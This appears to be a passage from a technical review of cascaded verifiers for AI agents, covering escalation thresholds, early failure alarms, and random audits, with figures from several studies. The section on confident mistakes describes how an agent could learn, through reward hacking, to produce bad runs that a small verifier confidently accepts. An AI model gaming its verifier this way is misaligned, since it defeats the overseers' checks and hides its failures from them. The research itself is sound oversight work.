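To be useful, a small verifier needs scores that are informative as well as calibrated, which means that many of them lie close to 0 or 1. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, a verifier that scores every run at 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell successful runs from failed ones. In a test by Kiyani and colleagues, DeepSeek-Chat scored GPT-4o mini's solutions to maths problems. On easy problems, its scores averaged 0.90 for correct solutions and 0.33 for wrong ones. On the hardest problems, the averages were 0.64 and 0.26, so more solutions fell between the thresholds and needed a strong check.

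### Adjusting the thresholds during use

Few developers know exactly how much harm each mistake does, and many small verifiers are poorly calibrated. The same study therefore offers an algorithm that requires neither this knowledge nor a well-calibrated verifier. The developer sets targets for the share of failures the system may wrongly accept and the share of successes it may wrongly reject. The algorithm then adjusts the thresholds as verdicts arrive from the strong verifier.

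The algorithm also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong verifier, because verdicts on escalated cases alone cannot show that the accept threshold is too low. Suppose the target for wrong acceptances is 5%, the step size is 0.01 and the system checks 10% of the runs it would otherwise accept. If one of these checks finds a failure, the accept threshold rises by 0.095 (0.01 × 0.95 ÷ 0.10). Dividing by 0.10 makes the failure count ten times, to account for similar runs that were not checked. When the strong verifier finds a failure among the escalated cases, the threshold falls by 0.0005 (0.01 × 0.05). The rises and falls balance when 5% of all failures score above the threshold. A matching rule adjusts the reject threshold.

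The algorithm's guarantee holds even if the small verifier is bad or the agent changes over time. Both error rates stay below their targets plus a margin, with a probability that the developer chooses. The margin is wide at first. For the settings above and 95% confidence, it is about 43 percentage points after 1,000 failures and 5 points after 40,000. The algorithm did much better than this worst case on three sets of maths problems, where the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.3% with both targets at 5%.

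The number of strong checks saved depended on the quality of the small verifier's scores. On small Sudoku puzzles, the strong verifier was a program that knew the solution. Using it to check every move solved 44.2% of puzzles, with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, and the small verifier alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest maths problems, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks when everything got a strong check.

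In both tests the strong verifier had the right answer. If a frontier judge replaces it, the guarantee limits only how often the system disagrees with that judge. The guarantee also applies to the average over all runs, so the system could meet a 5% target while accepting nearly every failure of one rare kind.

### Accuracy at different escalation rates

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each additional escalation improved accuracy. Their small judge, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, chose the better of two written responses. When it was uncertain, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, decided instead.

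They measured uncertainty by how unfamiliar a pair of responses was relative to the reward model's training data. A stronger judge may know more about an unfamiliar pair, but it may not help when two responses are nearly equal in quality, because that is a close call for any judge. The table compares sending unfamiliar pairs with sending the same number at random, on two benchmarks of response pairs. RM-Bench is the harder one, because many of its wrong answers differ only subtly from the right ones or look more polished.

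| RewardBench pairs escalated | Accuracy, most uncertain | Accuracy, random | RM-Bench pairs escalated | Accuracy, most uncertain | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
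| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

At the highest escalation rate tested short of 100%, escalating uncertain pairs recovered 86% of the possible gain on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench, while escalating random pairs recovered 36% and 45%. Escalating by uncertainty saved a smaller share of the time than of the calls, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs. Escalating 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs took 609 seconds, 55% of the 1,113 seconds needed to escalate them all.

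The benefit for training was less clear. Xu and colleagues used the combined judge to train a chat model, with DeepSeek-R1 deciding 18.3% of the comparisons. The chat model's win rate on a set of difficult prompts was 29.8%, compared with 28.1% when the reward model decided every comparison and 28.5% when the comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 were chosen at random. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so these differences could be due to chance.

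Escalation saves less computation when the strong judge needs only a few times as much as the weak one. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a compressed 0.6-billion-parameter reward model chose among 32 answers and escalated doubtful choices to an 8-billion-parameter model. Escalating 25% of the problems recovered 84% of the 1.7-point accuracy gap between the models, but cut computation by only about half because the larger model needed just five times as much computation as the smaller one.

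### Decision models as the first judge

Decision models are well suited to picking out doubtful cases because they return a probability with every answer. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had Jev compare pairs of responses and escalate a pair to GPT-6 Astra whenever its confidence was below 0.9. They fixed this threshold before testing it on 1,610 new pairs. Jev escalated 31.5% of them, including 85% of the pairs it had judged wrongly. The combined system was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost.

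The saving was much smaller on hard problems. On the JudgeBench pairs, Jev escalated 65% and the system cost 33% less than GPT-6. On two other sets, Jev escalated 74%, and the system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% but cost only 25% less.

Other cheap models worked less well as the first judge. GPT-4.1 mini's confidence was so uninformative that the system escalated 92% of the JudgeBench pairs. With Gemini 3 Flash, the system escalated only 20% but scored 4.4 points below GPT-6. A developer therefore needs to test the small model's confidence as well as its accuracy.

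Setting the threshold takes some labelled cases. Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing it from about 100 labels. Picking the cheapest threshold whose measured loss stayed within two points left a 45% risk that the real loss would exceed two points. Requiring the upper end of the loss estimate to stay within two points cut this risk to about 5%, but sent more cases to the frontier model.

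A small model's confidence may help decide which cases to escalate on one task but not on another. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) used Jev and GPT-6 Astra to check whether documents supported 495 claims. Escalating the claims Jev was unsure about gave a balanced accuracy of 74.1% at $2.92 per 1,000 claims, against 73.8% at $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra alone. But escalating the same share of claims at random did as well, so using Jev's confidence had no measurable benefit. The two models were almost equally accurate on their own, so escalation had little room to improve accuracy.

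The system also accepted more of the unsupported claims than GPT-6 did (19.2% versus 14.1%), though fewer than Jev (23.2%). For an agent verifier that supplies rewards, the gap with GPT-6 would matter more than the tie in balanced accuracy.

### Stopping a failing run early

A verifier can also raise an alarm while the agent is still working, but checking after every step gives it many chances to be wrong. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. After each step, their method takes all of the verifier's scores so far and estimates

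M = probability of these scores in a failed run ÷ probability of these scores in a successful run.

The method flags a run as a likely failure if M passes a limit. To set the limit, it takes the highest M from each of a set of past successful runs and chooses a value that few of those runs exceeded. With the paper's settings, this step requires at least 49 successful runs to keep the false-alarm rate to at most 10%. Estimating M requires other labelled runs, and a few hundred runs in total worked well.

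A calibrated score with a simple cut-off does not give this protection. Suppose that out of 10,000 runs, a verifier scores 9,900 at 0.005 and 100 at 0.5, and that both scores match the true success rates. About 50 runs in each group succeed, so rejecting every run that scores below 0.01 discards about half of all the successes.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the method flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones when the limit on false alarms was 40%. Applying the same 40% cut-off directly to the verifier's scores flagged 84% of failures but also 60% of successes. On a set of maths problems, stopping flagged runs kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy and used 84% of the tokens, which is a poor trade unless tokens are scarce. A developer could instead send the flagged runs to the frontier model and use its verdict to decide whether to stop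 them.

The guarantee controls how often the method wrongly flags successful runs, not how often it misses failures. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the roles of success and failure would control missed failures instead, which is more useful for training rewards. Either version assumes that new runs resemble the labelled ones, so a developer would have to keep resetting the limit as the agent's behaviour changes during reinforcement learning.

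### What escalation could do for computer-use judges

All the escalation experiments above used text. For judges that read screenshots, the *OSReward* results allow a rough estimate. If GPT-5-mini judged the 735 ordinary trajectories and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the 284 hard ones, the pair would accept 92% of successes and reject 88% of failures. Their combined accuracy would be 89.8%, the same as Opus alone, at about 2.6 cents per verdict instead of 8.4. Sending Opus 284 trajectories chosen at random would cost the same, but accuracy would be only about 87.1%.

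A real system would probably fall between these figures, because trajectories were classed as hard when humans disagreed about them, not when GPT-5-mini was uncertain. OS-Shepherd-9B may identify the hard trajectories even less reliably, because its training left out the disputed runs. The runs on which VeriCUA abstains would be natural candidates to send to a frontier model.

Existing benchmarks can also make this task look easier than it is. The web-agent test in *To Jev or Not to Jev* excluded trajectories that experts had labelled "unsure", which are among the cases an escalation rule most needs to recognise.

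### Confident mistakes

Escalation cannot correct a failed run that the small verifier scores at 0.97, because the run is never sent to the frontier model. Polished presentation seems to make such mistakes more common. Among pairs where Jev's confidence was 0.90 to 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 when the wrong response was the more elaborately written one, and on 7 of 136 when both responses had the same style. Failed agent runs that look finished could mislead a judge similarly.

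Sending these cases to a stronger model would not always help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Li et al., 2026) compares Jev with several inexpensive language models and reports that they repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. It recommends measuring how often two judges make the same mistakes, on the labelled cases used to set the threshold, before relying on escalation.

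The system's own statistics will not reveal the errors that the checker misses. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), a small model answered school maths questions, GPT-4o mini checked each answer, and a stronger model replaced the answers that GPT-4o mini rejected. While the researchers repeatedly retrained the small model on the replacements, the error rate estimated by the checker stayed near 3%, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This result comes from a single training run, but the gap is too large for variation between runs to explain.

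More capable models made mistakes that were harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues also found. The same checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. When GPT-4.1 checked answers to harder problems, it missed few errors, but it rejected 46% of answers when only 39% were wrong, which used up much of the saving.

Retraining a small verifier on frontier verdicts leaves a similar gap if those verdicts cover only escalated runs, because the training data then omits every run the small verifier misjudged with confidence. If the same system also rewards an agent, the agent could learn, through reward hacking, to produce bad runs that the small verifier confidently accepts. Fewer runs would then be escalated and the bill would fall, so the system would appear to be improving.

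### Random audits

To find out what escalation misses, the developer has to examine a random sample of confident verdicts. Suppose the small verifier confidently accepts 400 runs, and people examine 100 of them and find five failures. The best estimate is that 20 of the 400 are failures, but the true number could plausibly be from about 9 to 45. Even if the sample contained no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

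A frontier model can audit far more runs for the same money if it checks only some of the cases. In the 51,200-verdict training run, escalating 20% of cases would cost about $520 in total. Also sending the frontier model a random 5% of the remaining cases would add $90, bringing the total to about $610, compared with $2,300 for using GPT-5.5 throughout.

But a frontier auditor can greatly overstate how many failures the small verifier missed, as the reference judges did in Lee and colleagues' safety experiment. Suppose that 20 of the 400 accepted runs are failures and that GPT-5.5 audits them all. At its *OSReward* error rates, it would wrongly reject about 31 of the 380 successes. It would also catch about 14 of the 20 failures if they were as deceptive as the hard ones in *OSReward*. The audit would report about 45 failures, more than twice the true number. GPT-5.5 might reject fewer successes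 among runs that the small verifier found easy, but people should still examine a sample of both the runs it flags and the runs it passes.

The audit can sample some kinds of run more heavily than others. A developer might check 20% of runs longer than 30 steps, where judges tend to be less accurate, and 2% of the rest. To keep the overall estimate unbiased, each failure found among the long runs then counts as five, and each failure found among the rest counts as 50.
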